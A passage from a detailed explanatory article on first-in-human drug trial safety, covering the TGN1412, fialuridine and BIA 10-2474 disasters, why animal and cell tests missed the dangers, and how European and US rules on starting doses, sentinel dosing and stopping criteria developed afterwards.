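The trial is good evidence that the dose was the problem in London, because it showed that the same antibody can act on the human immune system without causing a cytokine storm. But neither trial tested doses between 7 micrograms per kilogram, which caused no apparent harm, and 100, which put six men in intensive care. Nobody knows where in that range the danger begins, or whether a mild reaction would give enough warning. Four doublings from 7 micrograms per kilogram would exceed the London dose.

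Nor does TAB08's record excuse the macaque tests. TheraMAB found its doses with human cells, which is what TeGenero's safety case had lacked.

TheraMAB next gave the drug to 18 patients with rheumatoid arthritis at four-week intervals. Some had short fevers with IL-6 in their blood, so the lower doses still had immune side effects. Most patients improved by at least 20 percent on a standard arthritis score. Tyrsin and colleagues acknowledge that this result needed confirmation in a double-blind trial, which was under way in 2016. Confirmation is all the more important because five of the paper's seven authors worked for TheraMAB and a sixth advised it.

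### Replacing animal tests for antibodies

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out its requirement for animal tests of antibodies and some other drugs. It wants companies to rely more on computer models, human cells and laboratory-grown tissues, and on safety data from countries where people have already taken the drug. The agency aims to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years.

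The macaque tests of TGN1412 were expensive and met regulatory standards, but they wrongly indicated that the drug was safe. A test using donated human blood and a plastic plate would have revealed the danger. The problem extends beyond drugs that target CD28, as TGN1412 did. Four months before the London trial, the Academy of Medical Sciences warned that most therapeutic antibodies are so selective for their human target that they may have little effect in the animals used to test them. In that case, an animal that stays healthy is weak evidence of safety and can make a company overconfident.

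But the standard test on human cells, with the antibody in solution, also failed to reveal the danger, just as the macaque tests had. Researchers found a test that worked only after the disaster, partly by luck, and laboratories now use TGN1412 to check that their versions of the test work. Such tests should be good at catching drugs that cause harm the way TGN1412 did, but there is less reason to trust them with a drug that does harm in some new way.

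These tests also have practical weaknesses. Testing an antibody stuck to plastic can reveal that it is dangerous, but as Tyrsin and colleagues explain, it cannot show how the response changes with the dose in solution, which researchers need to know to choose a trial's first dose. NIBSC found the tests difficult to set up and has been preparing reference materials so that different laboratories get consistent results. Some newer versions add the cells that line blood vessels, to make conditions more like those in the body. *Perspective of using in vitro models to understand immunotherapy-induced cytokine release syndrome* warns that blood cells may attack these added cells because they come from another person, which raises cytokine levels even without a drug and makes the test less sensitive.

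Drugs can also be tested in ways that fall between macaque studies and tests on cells in a plastic plate. Sims cites an experiment in mice with transplanted human immune cells. When researchers gave these mice the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived, they lost T cells from their blood. The same happened to the volunteers, but not to the macaques. The experiment used a single dose, so it could not have set a starting dose for people, but it might have led someone to question the macaque result.

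The case for dropping an animal test is strongest when researchers know that the species cannot respond to the drug, as they now know about macaques and CD28 superagonists. With a new kind of drug, they often don't know which cells or organs will react. A cell test covers only the cells researchers thought to include, whereas an animal study at least exposes every organ to the drug.

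## Harm that appears late: fialuridine and BIA 10-2474

The six men who received TGN1412 fell ill within about an hour and a half, so waiting a day after dosing the first man would probably have protected the others. Some drugs take much longer to do visible harm. In 1993 fialuridine, a treatment for hepatitis B, caused liver failure in patients after two to three months of daily doses. In January 2016 BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller, killed a healthy volunteer in Rennes, France, who had taken it for five days. In both cases earlier groups had taken the drug without obvious serious harm, and more people fell ill after they had stopped taking it.

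### Fialuridine in short courses

Chronic hepatitis B can scar the liver and lead to cancer. In the early 1990s the only approved drug, interferon, required injections, had serious side effects and suppressed the virus in about a third of patients. Fialuridine could be taken by mouth. It was a nucleoside analogue, a molecule that resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. When the virus copies its DNA, it builds in the analogue and the copying fails.

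The US health department later commissioned a full account of the trials, the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995). In the first trial, some patients had both HIV and hepatitis B. The hepatitis virus almost vanished from the blood of most of these patients and stayed low for as long as four to six weeks after they stopped the drug. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, then treated 24 people with hepatitis B for 28 days. Its doctors wanted a longer course but had too little animal data to support one. Side effects were mild, and nobody needed a lower dose. Nine patients cleared the virus from their blood, but a year later it was back in six of them, which was a good reason to try longer treatment.

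According to *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery*, 67 people took fialuridine for two to four weeks and showed no signs of liver toxicity during treatment. Within six months, three of them had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. All had been ill before they took the drug, and the investigators attributed the deaths they knew of to causes other than the drug.

### The 24-week trial

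In March 1993 the NIH began a trial in which 15 patients were to take fialuridine for 24 weeks, at 0.10 or 0.25 mg per kg of body weight a day. For a 70 kg patient that is 7 or 17.5 mg. Some earlier patients had taken more than 1,000 mg in about four weeks, or at least 36 mg a day, so the new trial's daily doses were lower than some already given. The trial instead increased the length of treatment, sixfold in one step.

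For eight weeks the patients had only mild complaints, and the virus in their blood fell steeply. After the ninth week their nausea, vomiting and cramps grew worse, and by mid-June three had stopped the drug. On 25 June one of the three was hospitalized with a failing liver, 17 days after the last dose. The investigators halted the trial the next day and examined all 15 patients within days. Six more developed severe toxicity over the following weeks. Five of the seven died, and the other two probably survived only because they received liver transplants.

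All seven had taken the drug for at least nine weeks. The 11 patients from the 28-day trial enrolled first, and four new patients joined about two months later. None of these four had reached the ninth week when the trial ended, and none was among the seven. Their late start, whatever the reason for it, protected them as a long wait between cohorts would have.

The treatment looked safer than it was because the first eight weeks had gone well. Even a time-to-event design, which partially counts participants who have not finished their observation period, would have overstated its safety if it had weighted every week equally.

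### How the damage built up

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have their own DNA. Fialuridine's active form inhibits DNA polymerase γ, the enzyme that copies this DNA, so the cell gradually loses it. The drug also becomes part of the DNA. Cells without enough working mitochondria produce lactic acid and cannot burn fat properly. The patients had dangerous amounts of lactic acid in their blood, and fat filled their liver cells.

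A cell has many copies of its mitochondrial DNA and can spare some of them, which would explain the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that treatment destroys 15 percent of the remaining copies each week and that the liver fails when only 20 percent are left. After four weeks, 52 percent of the copies remain (0.85⁴) and the patient feels well. After ten weeks, 20 percent remain (0.85¹⁰) and the liver fails. A patient who stops in the ninth week is already close to liver failure, and drug lodged in the DNA may continue to interfere with recovery.

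Doctors usually detect liver damage by measuring aminotransferases, enzymes that leak into the blood from injured liver cells. The levels hardly changed in these patients. Doctors might have misread a rise anyway, because these enzymes often increase when a hepatitis B treatment is working and the immune system attacks infected cells.

The investigators also believed that the body cleared fialuridine quickly, because an early blood test had given a half-life of one to four hours. A more sensitive test, ready only in mid-June 1993, gave 28 to 30 hours. A day after a dose, less than 2 percent is left if the half-life is four hours, but 56 percent is left if it is 29 hours. At 29 hours, daily doses would raise the level to about 2.3 times that after the first dose. But the level would stop rising within about a week, so the build-up cannot explain a nine-week delay. The Institute of Medicine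 doubted that the longer half-life alone would have led anyone to stop a treatment that seemed to be working.

### Why the animals stayed well

Toxicity studies in mice, rats, dogs and primates did not indicate that fialuridine would harm the human liver, according to *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction*. Attarwala reports that animals tolerated doses a hundred times the human dose. Some had bone marrow or heart damage, but none had signs of mitochondrial injury.

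The safety margin was large partly because the animal tests were short. FIAC is a closely related drug that the body converts to fialuridine. In two studies of FIAC, monkeys received 3 mg/kg a day for 90 days and dogs received 25 mg/kg a day for 30 days. The dogs' dose was a hundred times the higher dose in the NIH trial, but the NIH patients were also well after 30 days. The Institute of Medicine later recommended that companies dose animals for at least as long as they plan to treat people, and keep watching some of the animals after dosing ends.

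Longer tests might still have missed the problem, since the 90-day tests already lasted about as long as the patients took to fall ill. Researchers later reproduced the liver damage in mice whose livers were made up largely of human cells, which suggests that human liver cells are unusually vulnerable. As with TGN1412, giving animals high doses did not make up for the difference between their cells' reactions and those of human cells.

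### The disputed warnings

One of the earlier deaths closely resembled those of 1993. Patient 4D, a 59-year-old man, died four months after finishing the 28-day course. He had lactic acid in his blood, pancreatitis and a fatty liver, but surgeons had removed his gallbladder after the course, which made the cause of death hard to establish. The Institute of Medicine now regards his death as the first unequivocally caused by fialuridine.

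In November 1993, an FDA task force reviewed four trials in patients, one in healthy volunteers and 17 in animals, according to Public Citizen's *Response to the FDA Task Force Report on Fialuridine* (1993). The task force wanted investigators to assume in future that any harmful event during or after a trial was an effect of the drug. In May 1994, the FDA sent warning letters to the investigators and companies, criticizing how they had reported adverse events.

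Weeks later, the NIH's own panel reached a very different conclusion, calling the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). Pink Sheet's *Lilly/Oclassen's FIAU* reports a congressman's complaint that two agencies of the same department had reached contradictory conclusions.

The Institute of Medicine largely sided with the NIH. It objected that assuming the worst means ignoring other evidence about why a sick patient died, and can lead companies to abandon useful drugs. Counting deaths would not have settled whether the drug was harmful either. The Institute assumed that 2 to 4 percent of hepatitis B patients like these would die in a year. At that rate, a group of 24 would have a 21 to 38 percent chance of at least one death within six months, even if the drug were harmless.

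Critics also pointed to a trial that the drug company Eli Lilly ran in healthy people in the spring of 1993. Two of the 16 volunteers had marked rises in liver enzymes after two doses of 5 mg. Neither had hepatitis B, so the rises could not have come from their bodies clearing the virus. The Institute thought Lilly had been right to continue, because both volunteers felt well and had taken very little of the drug. The rises may also have been unrelated to the later deaths, since the fatal toxicity barely affected these enzymes.

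Patient 4D's death was the stronger warning because his combination of symptoms was unusual. The NIH investigators took it seriously enough to tell patients in the new trial that fialuridine might have killed him, though the consent form did not list death as a risk. They also recognised the pattern at once when it returned in June. But they had started most of the patients within a few weeks of each other, on a course six times as long as his. The Institute doubted that any of its recommendations would have changed the outcome much. One was to consider whether the safety evidence justifies enrolling many patients at once. Following it might have saved lives, because anyone who had not started the drug by late June would have been spared.

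### Two dose ladders in Rennes

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474 and hired the French contractor Biotrial to test it. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts somewhat like cannabis. Bial hoped that raising anandamide levels would relieve nerve pain.

Two French government inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), in *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation*, give the doses and dates. One series of cohorts took a single dose each, and another took a dose every day for ten days:

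| Level | Single dose | Date (2015) | Daily dose | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 mg | 9 July | 2.5 mg | 6–15 October 2015 |
| 2 | 1.25 mg | August | 5 mg | 28 October–6 November 2015 |
| 3 | 2.5 mg | August | 10 mg | 17–26 November 2015 |
| 4 | 5 mg | 26 August | 20 mg | 9–18 December 2015 |
| 5 | 10 mg | 3 September | 50 mg | from 6 January 2016 |
| 6 | 20 mg | 16 September | 100 mg | never given |
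| 7 | 40 mg | 30 September | | |
| 8 | 100 mg | 9 October | | |

Each cohort had eight members, six on the drug and two on placebo. Biotrial used sentinels only for the first single dose, when one person on the drug and one on placebo were dosed a day before the rest. Another 12 volunteers took 40 mg twice, about three weeks apart, to test the effect of food.

By the end of 2015, 84 people had taken the drug without a serious reaction. The French medicines agency, ANSM, later asked a committee of independent experts to look for the cause of the accident. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) mentions one possible early sign. Two volunteers on 10 mg a day had blurred vision on two occasions, for 10 to 30 minutes each time. The trial's monitoring committee did not consider this relevant, and the blurring did not recur at higher doses.

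### 10 and 11 January 2016

On Sunday 10 January, the fifth day of dosing at 50 mg, one of the volunteers fell ill. Doctors at the unit saw him four times that day and sent him to Rennes University Hospital in the evening, when his symptoms became serious. His condition worsened early the next morning.

Biotrial's staff gave the other seven volunteers their sixth dose at 8 a.m. on Monday, more than ten hours after his admission. They had not asked the hospital how he was or told the other volunteers about his condition, and a scan of his brain was still pending. That afternoon Bial and Biotrial agreed to suspend the trial.

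The first volunteer was brain-dead three days after his symptoms began. The other five who had taken the drug entered hospital between 13 and 15 January, two to four days after their last dose. One had no symptoms. The other four had headaches, and some also had trouble with coordination, memory or staying alert. Two of the four got worse for several days before improving, and still had symptoms when they left hospital. The two volunteers on placebo stayed well.

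In *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase*, Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues describe damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the pons, part of the brainstem. ANSM's committee thought this unusual, symmetrical pattern pointed to a toxic effect. It found no plausible alternative, such as an infection or a mix-up of doses.

### Why five doses of 50 mg did more harm than one of 100 mg

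Volunteers who took a single 100 mg dose were unharmed, as were those who took 20 mg a day for ten days, or 200 mg in total. The first volunteer to fall ill had taken 250 mg in total. The size of a single dose is therefore a poor measure of the risk, and the total dose alone is not much better.

What matters more may be how much of the drug is in the body at one time. If someone takes a dose D every 24 hours and the drug's half-life is h hours, the amount present just after the nth dose is

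D(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), where r = 2^(−24/h)

The table gives this amount, in milligrams, for three half-lives:

| Half-life | One dose of 100 mg | Tenth dose of 20 mg | Fifth dose of 50 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 100 | 25 | 62 |
| 24 hours | 100 | 40 | 97 |
| 48 hours | 100 | 66 | 141 |

After single doses of 100 mg, the drug's average half-life in the blood was about 10 hours. If that had held for repeated doses, the last cohort would never have had as much drug in their bodies as the volunteers who took 100 mg once. But some members of that cohort had blood levels that were still rising at the fifth and sixth doses, when a 10-hour half-life would have made them level off by about the third. High doses probably saturated the body's means of removing the drug. ANSM's committee also thought the drug had probably accumulated in the brain, where it may have stayed longer than in the blood.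 If its half-life there was 48 hours, the last cohort would have reached a higher level than anyone before them.

Harm can also accumulate when the drug does not build up in the body. Some drugs bind to an enzyme so tightly that it stays blocked until the body makes more. A day after a dose of BIA 10-2474, the enzyme FAAH was still strongly inhibited, even when the test could no longer measure the drug in the blood, and it had not fully recovered after three days. Suppose each daily dose also blocked 30 percent of the remaining working molecules of some other enzyme, and none recovered overnight. After one dose, 70 percent would still work, and after five, 0.7⁵, or 17 percent.

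### Ten times the dose that blocked the enzyme

In the volunteers, a single dose of 0.25 mg blocked about half of FAAH's activity, and 5 mg blocked almost all of it. The last cohort took 50 mg every day, ten times that amount. Since this dose could hardly block any more FAAH, the extra drug was much more likely to cause harm than to add to the intended effect.

The simple occupancy formula used for TGN1412 shows why. If 0.25 mg blocks half of FAAH, a dose D blocks a share D/(D + 0.25), which is 95 percent at 5 mg and so fits the observations reasonably well. ANSM's committee reports that the drug blocked some other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed for FAAH. For an enzyme that needs 50 times as much, the share is D/(D + 12.5):

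| Dose | FAAH blocked | Other enzyme blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mg | 50% | 2% |
| 5 mg | 95% | 29% |
| 20 mg | 99% | 62% |
| 50 mg | 99.5% | 80% |

Raising the dose from 5 to 50 mg increases the share of FAAH blocked by less than 5 percentage points and the share of the other enzyme blocked by about 51. Pfizer's FAAH drug, PF-04457845, had a ratio of about 14,000 rather than 50. With that ratio, a 50 mg dose would block about 1 percent of the other enzyme. These figures treat dose as proportional to concentration and ignore build-up over several days. They also cannot explain the accident on their own, because by the same formula a single 100 mg dose, which caused no harm, would have blocked 89 percent of the other enzyme. If this was the mechanism, the blockage probably had to last for days to injure the brain.

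Bial planned to test doses of up to 100 mg, 20 times the dose that blocked FAAH almost completely. ANSM's committee called this maximum "absolutely excessive", though companies have some reason to test doses above the one that works, since some patients will take too much or clear the drug slowly. The plan had looked more reasonable before the trial, because animal data suggested that complete inhibition would take 10 to 40 mg in people. The committee thought Bial and Biotrial should have revised the doses as results from the volunteers came in.

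### The evidence for off-target binding

FAAH is one of about 300 related enzymes called serine hydrolases, and Bial had tested its drug against only a few of the others. In *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins of the FAAH inhibitor BIA 10-2474*, van Esbroeck, Janssen and colleagues searched more widely and identified other proteins that the drug bound. The review *Alcohol-Endocannabinoid Interactions* describes these off-target effects as specific to this drug and the likely cause of disturbed metabolism and cell death.

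Experience with similar drugs supports this explanation. Regulators suspended trials of other FAAH inhibitors after the accident, and the FDA concluded that BIA 10-2474 had a "unique toxicity", according to BioCentury's *FDA* (2016). The EMA agreed. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* notes that hundreds of people have taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm. If blocking FAAH had caused the brain damage, some of these people should have been injured too, and so should the volunteers who took 5 to 20 mg of BIA 10-2474 every day.

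ANSM's committee considered a second possibility, that a fragment of the molecule breaks off and attaches to proteins in the brain, but could not choose between the two. It also could not explain why four animal species had not shown the same damage. Some animals on very high doses had neurological signs, and *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports unsteadiness and weakness even at doses below the toxic range. The committee found damage in the hippocampus of three rodents and the brainstem of some monkeys, both close to the areas damaged in the volunteers. It did not think anyone should have recognised this as a warning, because rodents often have such damage at very high doses and investigators who know the outcome can always find something that seems to match it.

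### What the French investigators criticised

The inspectors and ANSM's committee agreed that the trial had complied with the rules, but that the rules had not been enough. Both criticised the step from 20 to 50 mg a day, which multiplied the dose by 2.5, whereas earlier steps in the repeated-dose series had doubled it. The committee said it was common sense to take smaller steps towards the end, where the danger is greater.

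Biotrial also raised the daily dose from 20 mg to 50 mg without the most relevant data. The laboratory had not finished measuring drug levels in the 20 mg cohort, so the team relied on those from the 10 mg cohort. It had waited 19 days between the last 20 mg dose and the first 50 mg dose, but the wait was of limited use without the results. At 20 mg a day, the amount of drug in the blood was already starting to rise faster than the dose.

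The stopping rule was weak too. The protocol required escalation to be suspended if at least half of a cohort had severe reactions, meaning ones that prevented normal daily activities. It set no limit for serious reactions, such as those that put someone in hospital, and had no rule for stopping dosing within a cohort. One man's emergency admission therefore did not require dosing to stop. The European minimum rules of 2017 require a stop after a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused.

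d'Autume and Duhamel found three major failings in what happened next. Biotrial did not find out how the first volunteer was before dosing the others, and it did not tell the others what had happened and ask whether they still wanted to take part. Biotrial and Bial then waited until 14 January to inform ANSM. The inspectors rejected the idea that the hospital should have kept Biotrial informed, because its only duty was to treat the patient.

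The two investigations disagree about whether Biotrial considered the drug a possible cause of the man's illness on Sunday evening. ANSM's committee inferred from the Monday doses that it had not. The inspectors reported that Biotrial had acknowledged a possible link when the man entered hospital. Their account is probably more reliable, since they were investigating the company's conduct, and it makes the decision to continue dosing harder to defend. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action* reports that Biotrial firmly rejected the inspectors' conclusions and complained that the procedure was unfair. The health minister gave the company a month to produce a plan for improvement or lose its permission to run phase I trials.

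### Waiting longer and reporting faster

The doctors in the NIH trial stopped treatment within a day of the first liver failure, but that was too late for six other patients. Earlier courses had lasted four weeks or less, and the toxicity became visible only in the ninth week. Faster reporting in June 1993 could have done little about such a long delay. The team would have needed to lengthen the treatment in smaller steps, or treat a few patients for several months before starting the rest.

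The investigators in Rennes had a clear reason to stop dosing on Sunday evening, and a call to the hospital before 8 a.m. on Monday would have made it clearer. Nobody knows whether skipping the sixth dose would have prevented any injuries. The other volunteers had already taken five doses, and the man who died had taken no more than that. But the sixth dose raised their total by a fifth while the drug was probably still building up in their bodies.

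Sentinels could have protected people in both trials, but only with a long enough head start. If one volunteer in Rennes had started a day ahead, as in the first single-dose cohort, the others would have been spared only one dose. A head start of the full ten-day course would have spared them every dose if the sentinel had developed symptoms. Five of the six people on the drug did, so a sentinel chosen at random would have had an 83 percent chance of giving a warning. In the NIH trial, seven of the ten patients treated for more than two months had severe toxicity. Two sentinels chosen at random from those ten would have had a 93 percent chance of including at least one of the seven, but the other patients would have had to wait at least three months. Chronic hepatitis B usually progresses over years, so most of them could probably have waited safely.

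## How first-in-human trials are run since TGN1412

The Rennes trial complied with rules that European regulators had written because of TGN1412. Those rules dealt mainly with the first dose and the first few people to receive it, but the Rennes drug, BIA 10-2474, caused harm on the fifth day of repeated dosing. Regulators then extended the rules, so the current procedure responds to both accidents.

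### The Duff report and the first European guideline

The Expert Scientific Group on Phase One Clinical Trials (2006), which Gordon Duff led for the British government, made 22 recommendations in its final report. According to FDAnews' *UK Commission Calls for New Phase I Clinical Trial Rules*, the report covers biological drugs that act in new ways, drugs highly specific to one species, and drugs aimed at the immune system.

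The group wanted staff in trials like the one in London to give the first dose to one person and then wait long enough for a reaction to develop, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. It also wanted regulators to consult outside experts about risky drugs and companies to base the first dose on more kinds of evidence (PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*). *Trial Catastrophe Lends Impetus to Reform* (O'Donnell, 2007) reports that British regulators had already adopted interim precautions while they waited for European rules.

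The European Medicines Agency's first draft of its *Guideline on requirements for first-in-man clinical trials for potential high-risk medicinal products* (2007) set stricter rules for potentially high-risk drugs. These included a very low first dose, an infusion lasting perhaps several hours, and long waits after the first person and the first cohort, according to CORDIS's *EMEA issues draft guidelines on clinical trials for potentially high-risk drugs*. Drug companies objected to the "high-risk" label. The agency dropped it from the final version, in force from September 2007, and told companies to look for risk factors in every new drug, as PharmaTimes' *Final FIH trial guideline drops controversial high-risk definition* reports. This was probably an improvement, because BIA 10-2474 belonged to a class of drugs that other companies had already tested in people, and might never have received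 the label.

### Choosing the first dose

Under the European Medicines Agency's current *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), a company first sets out how uncertain it is about the drug. Reasons for caution include a new way of acting, long-lasting or irreversible binding to the target, an effect that rises steeply with dose, and doubt about whether the test animals respond as people do.

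The company then estimates three doses. The first is derived from the NOAEL, the highest dose that did the animals no harm. The second is the MABEL, or minimum anticipated biological effect level, which is the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people and is estimated partly from tests on human cells. The third is the dose at which the drug should start to have its intended effect. Healthy volunteers should start below this dose unless the company has a strong scientific reason to go higher. The EMA lets the company base the first dose on any of the three, depending on how much uncertainty there is, and expects it to apply a safety factor.

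*Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* shows the calculation for a cancer drug that binds T cells with one arm and tumour cells with the other. The MABEL method gave 4.9 nanograms per kilogram and the NOAEL method gave 3.2, so the company started at 3. For TGN1412, the NOAEL method had allowed up to 1.6 milligrams per kilogram, about 1,600 times the dose that Sims calculated from the drug's binding. A gap that large is a reason to suspect that the animals respond differently from people.

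When doses are very small, losing even a little of the drug to the container or infusion line can matter. If staff prepare a dose of 210 nanograms and 100 stick, the patient receives 110. If they prepare 420 for each patient in the next cohort and again lose 100, each receives 320, so a planned doubling becomes almost a tripling. The EMA asks companies to check for such losses before the trial.

### Waiting times and exposure limits

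The EMA expects every cohort, in both single-dose and repeated-dose trials, to start with one person on the drug, plus another on placebo if the trial has a placebo group. Staff review the data from these first volunteers, called sentinels, before dosing the others. The wait depends on how fast the drug reaches its peak and leaves the body, how long its effects last, and how uncertain the company is about the drug, so the guideline doesn't set a number of hours. For a drug that blocks an enzyme, staff should consider monitoring volunteers until the enzyme has largely recovered, even if the drug has already left the blood.

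Before the next cohort starts, the team reviews safety data and usually measurements of the drug's levels and effects. It may sometimes go ahead when those measurements are incomplete, but the safety data must be complete.

The protocol also sets a maximum exposure to the drug. Teams compare this limit with the highest exposure in any one volunteer, because the average can stay below the limit even when someone who clears the drug slowly has exceeded it. For example, if the limit is 100 units and five volunteers reach 70 while the sixth reaches 110, the average is only 77. When setting the limit, the company should consider the exposure at which the drug completely blocks or activates its target.

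This last point would have mattered most in Rennes. The EMA now wants single doses to have produced at least the exposure that the team expects from repeated dosing. Biotrial's plan would have passed that check, judged by the half-life measured after single doses. But Biotrial would have found it much harder to justify giving ten times the dose that blocked the target enzyme almost completely.

The guideline asks for separate rules for when to stop dosing a volunteer, dosing a cohort, increasing the dose, moving to the next part of the trial, and the trial as a whole, though some may share the same criteria. Each rule has to state whether the halt is temporary or final. If a dose level triggers a rule that stops escalation, any extra cohort has to receive a lower dose. After a serious reaction, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) has to inform the participants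 before anyone receives another dose, which Biotrial did not do.

### Who can stop a trial and who must agree to continue

Several people and organisations can halt dosing on their own, but a dose increase needs agreement:

| | Can stop alone | Must agree to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Their own participation | Their own next dose |
| Investigator (the doctor in charge) | Dosing at the site, if safety requires it | Usually, as a member of the review group |
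| Sponsor | The whole trial | Yes |
| Safety review group | The next step, by withholding approval | Yes, in writing |
| Regulator | The whole trial | At the start, and for major changes to the protocol |
| Ethics committee | Depends on the country | At the start, and for major changes it reviews |

European law requires the sponsor and investigator to take urgent safety measures without waiting for permission. The investigator can also find out at once whether a sick volunteer received the drug or placebo, without asking the sponsor.

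The regulator normally takes no part in decisions between cohorts if the team stays within the protocol. Its main influence comes earlier, when it reviews the application. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports a meeting at which an MHRA official listed common objections to applications, including missing maximum doses and unclear stopping rules. Refusals were rare. In the Netherlands, regulators and ethics committees turned down about two to five of roughly 130 phase I trials a year.

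The review group is the weakest part of this arrangement. The EMA asks sponsors only to consider including experts from outside the study, so everyone in the group may work for the sponsor or the trial unit. After the G650 crash, the Flight Test Safety Committee gave stricter advice, calling for a safety officer independent of the test programme.

### Differences between countries and recent changes

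Regulators apply the European guideline differently. The MHRA accepted trials without sentinels if the company justified leaving them out, while the German regulator regularly objected when they were missing. The German official at the 2018 meeting also said that exposure must not exceed the NOAEL in the most sensitive animal species, but the EMA guideline bases the starting dose on the most relevant species, which may be less sensitive.

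In the United States, a company may begin a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can also use a hold to stop a trial already under way, and an ethics board can withdraw its approval. TeGenero used the FDA's 2005 method to choose the starting dose of TGN1412. The FDA's newer guidance on cancer doses does not cover the first dose in people.

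Bonate, Rogge and colleagues write in *Sentinel Dosing* (2025), a statement for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, that the FDA has issued no guidance on sentinels. In their experience, the FDA often asks for them anyway, and ethics boards differ in what they require. American practice is therefore closer to the European procedure than the written American rules are, but companies have less warning than in Europe of what reviewers will want.

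In August 2026 the EMA's website still presented the 2017 revision of *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials* as its guideline. The UK amended its trial regulations in 2025, and the changes took effect on 28 April 2026. They wrote into law a combined application to the MHRA and an ethics committee, but left starting doses and waiting times to guidance.

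An FDA draft of May 2026 would let companies developing cancer antibodies skip a three-month animal study for some immune-activating drugs, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company that tracks such documents. The companies would instead assess other evidence, such as tests on human cells and data from similar drugs. Without the three-month study, they would be less likely to see harm that builds up slowly.

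### When the first dose is too low

Healthy volunteers lose little by taking a very low first dose, because the drug was not going to help them anyway, but a patient with advanced cancer may lose their last chance of treatment. FDA scientists examined the first doses of immune-activating cancer antibodies and found that, for 44 percent of the antibodies, the first dose was at least 100 times lower than doses that patients later took with acceptable side effects.

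When the dose doubles at each step, a trial that starts a hundred times lower goes through seven dose levels before it reaches the higher dose. If each level takes three patients and six weeks, 21 patients receive lower doses over 42 weeks. Some of these patients may still benefit, because a drug sometimes works below the highest dose people can tolerate.

Saber (2023), in *Pharmacokinetic Models for First-in-Human (FIH) Dose Selection of Immune-Activating Products in Oncology*, tested a simple way for the FDA to calculate first doses:

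dose = C × CL × τ

C is the concentration the team wants in the blood, CL is the rate at which the body clears the drug, and τ is the time between doses. Clearance in people comes from clearance in animals, scaled by body weight W:

CL(human) = CL(animal) × (W(human)/W(animal))^b

With a 3 kg monkey, changing b from 0.75 to 0.85 and the patient's weight from 60 to 70 kg raises the dose by about half. The choice of C can change the dose far more. When Saber took C from laboratory tests of the drug's activity, the first doses the method gave for ordinary antibodies were 150 to 36,000 times lower than doses patients had received.

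For pembrolizumab, which helps T cells attack tumours, the method gave a first dose of 0.263 mg every three weeks, compared with an approved dose of 200 mg. Doubling the dose at each step would have meant ten levels below 200 mg. Using blood levels of a related approved drug instead gave 163 mg, or about 16 mg after dividing by ten for safety, which would have meant only four levels below 200 mg. In the published version, Saber, Thompson and Leighton (2024) likewise conclude that data from closely related drugs can improve the first dose. But the first drug of its kind, which is usually the one people know least about, has no such data.

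The case for very low first doses is strongest for drugs that, like ERY974, link T cells to tumour cells. FDA scientists compared methods for setting the first dose of 17 drugs that bind T cells through a protein called CD3. First doses based on animal studies or on receptor occupancy were close to or above the highest tolerated dose. Doses expected to produce 10 to 30 percent of the drug's maximum activity were acceptable.

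Receptor occupancy can be a poor guide to a drug's effect, as it was for ERY974. The concentration at which ERY974 occupied 10 percent of CD3 molecules was about 40,000 times the concentration that produced 10 percent of its maximum cell-killing effect. Sims had suggested less than 10 percent occupancy as a cautious start for TGN1412, but with ERY974, a dose chosen that way could have been disastrous.

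Raising each patient's dose gradually shortens the time they spend on a weak dose, and patients tolerated the CD3 drugs better this way. But a high dose that is safe after several smaller ones may be unsafe as a first dose. Doctors therefore have to keep increasing the dose gradually in later treatment, or test separately whether patients can do without the smaller doses.

### What a sentinel is worth

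Bonate and colleagues want companies to use sentinels only when a drug's properties justify it. For example, they doubt that a sentinel is needed for a drug that the body converts into an already approved medicine. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, had similarly objected to uniform rules before the 2017 revision. The EMA's guideline allows exceptions in proportion to the risk, although Bonate and colleagues describe its requirement as inflexible.

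Their better argument is that dosing one person first often fails to reveal a danger. If a drug seriously harms 10 percent of people, a single sentinel has a 10 percent chance of revealing the harm, and even six people have only a 47 percent chance. A sentinel who stays well could also make the staff overconfident.

The benefit can be estimated. Let p be the chance that the dose seriously harms each person, and suppose six people are due to receive it. If all six are dosed together, the expected number harmed is 6p. If one goes first and a serious reaction stops the dosing, it is

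p + (1 − p) × 5p = 6p − 5p²

The sentinel therefore prevents 5p² injuries on average: five if the drug harms everyone, as TGN1412 did, 1.25 if it harms half, and 0.05 if it harms a tenth. Sentinels are useful mainly against drugs that harm most of the people who take them, and only if symptoms appear during the wait.

This protection adds little time to a single-dose trial, since a one-day wait in each of eight cohorts adds only eight days. Waiting out a full course in a repeated-dose trial takes much longer, so it makes sense to reserve that for drugs with long-lasting effects or other signs that harm may build up.

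### Why low rates of harm do not show which rule works

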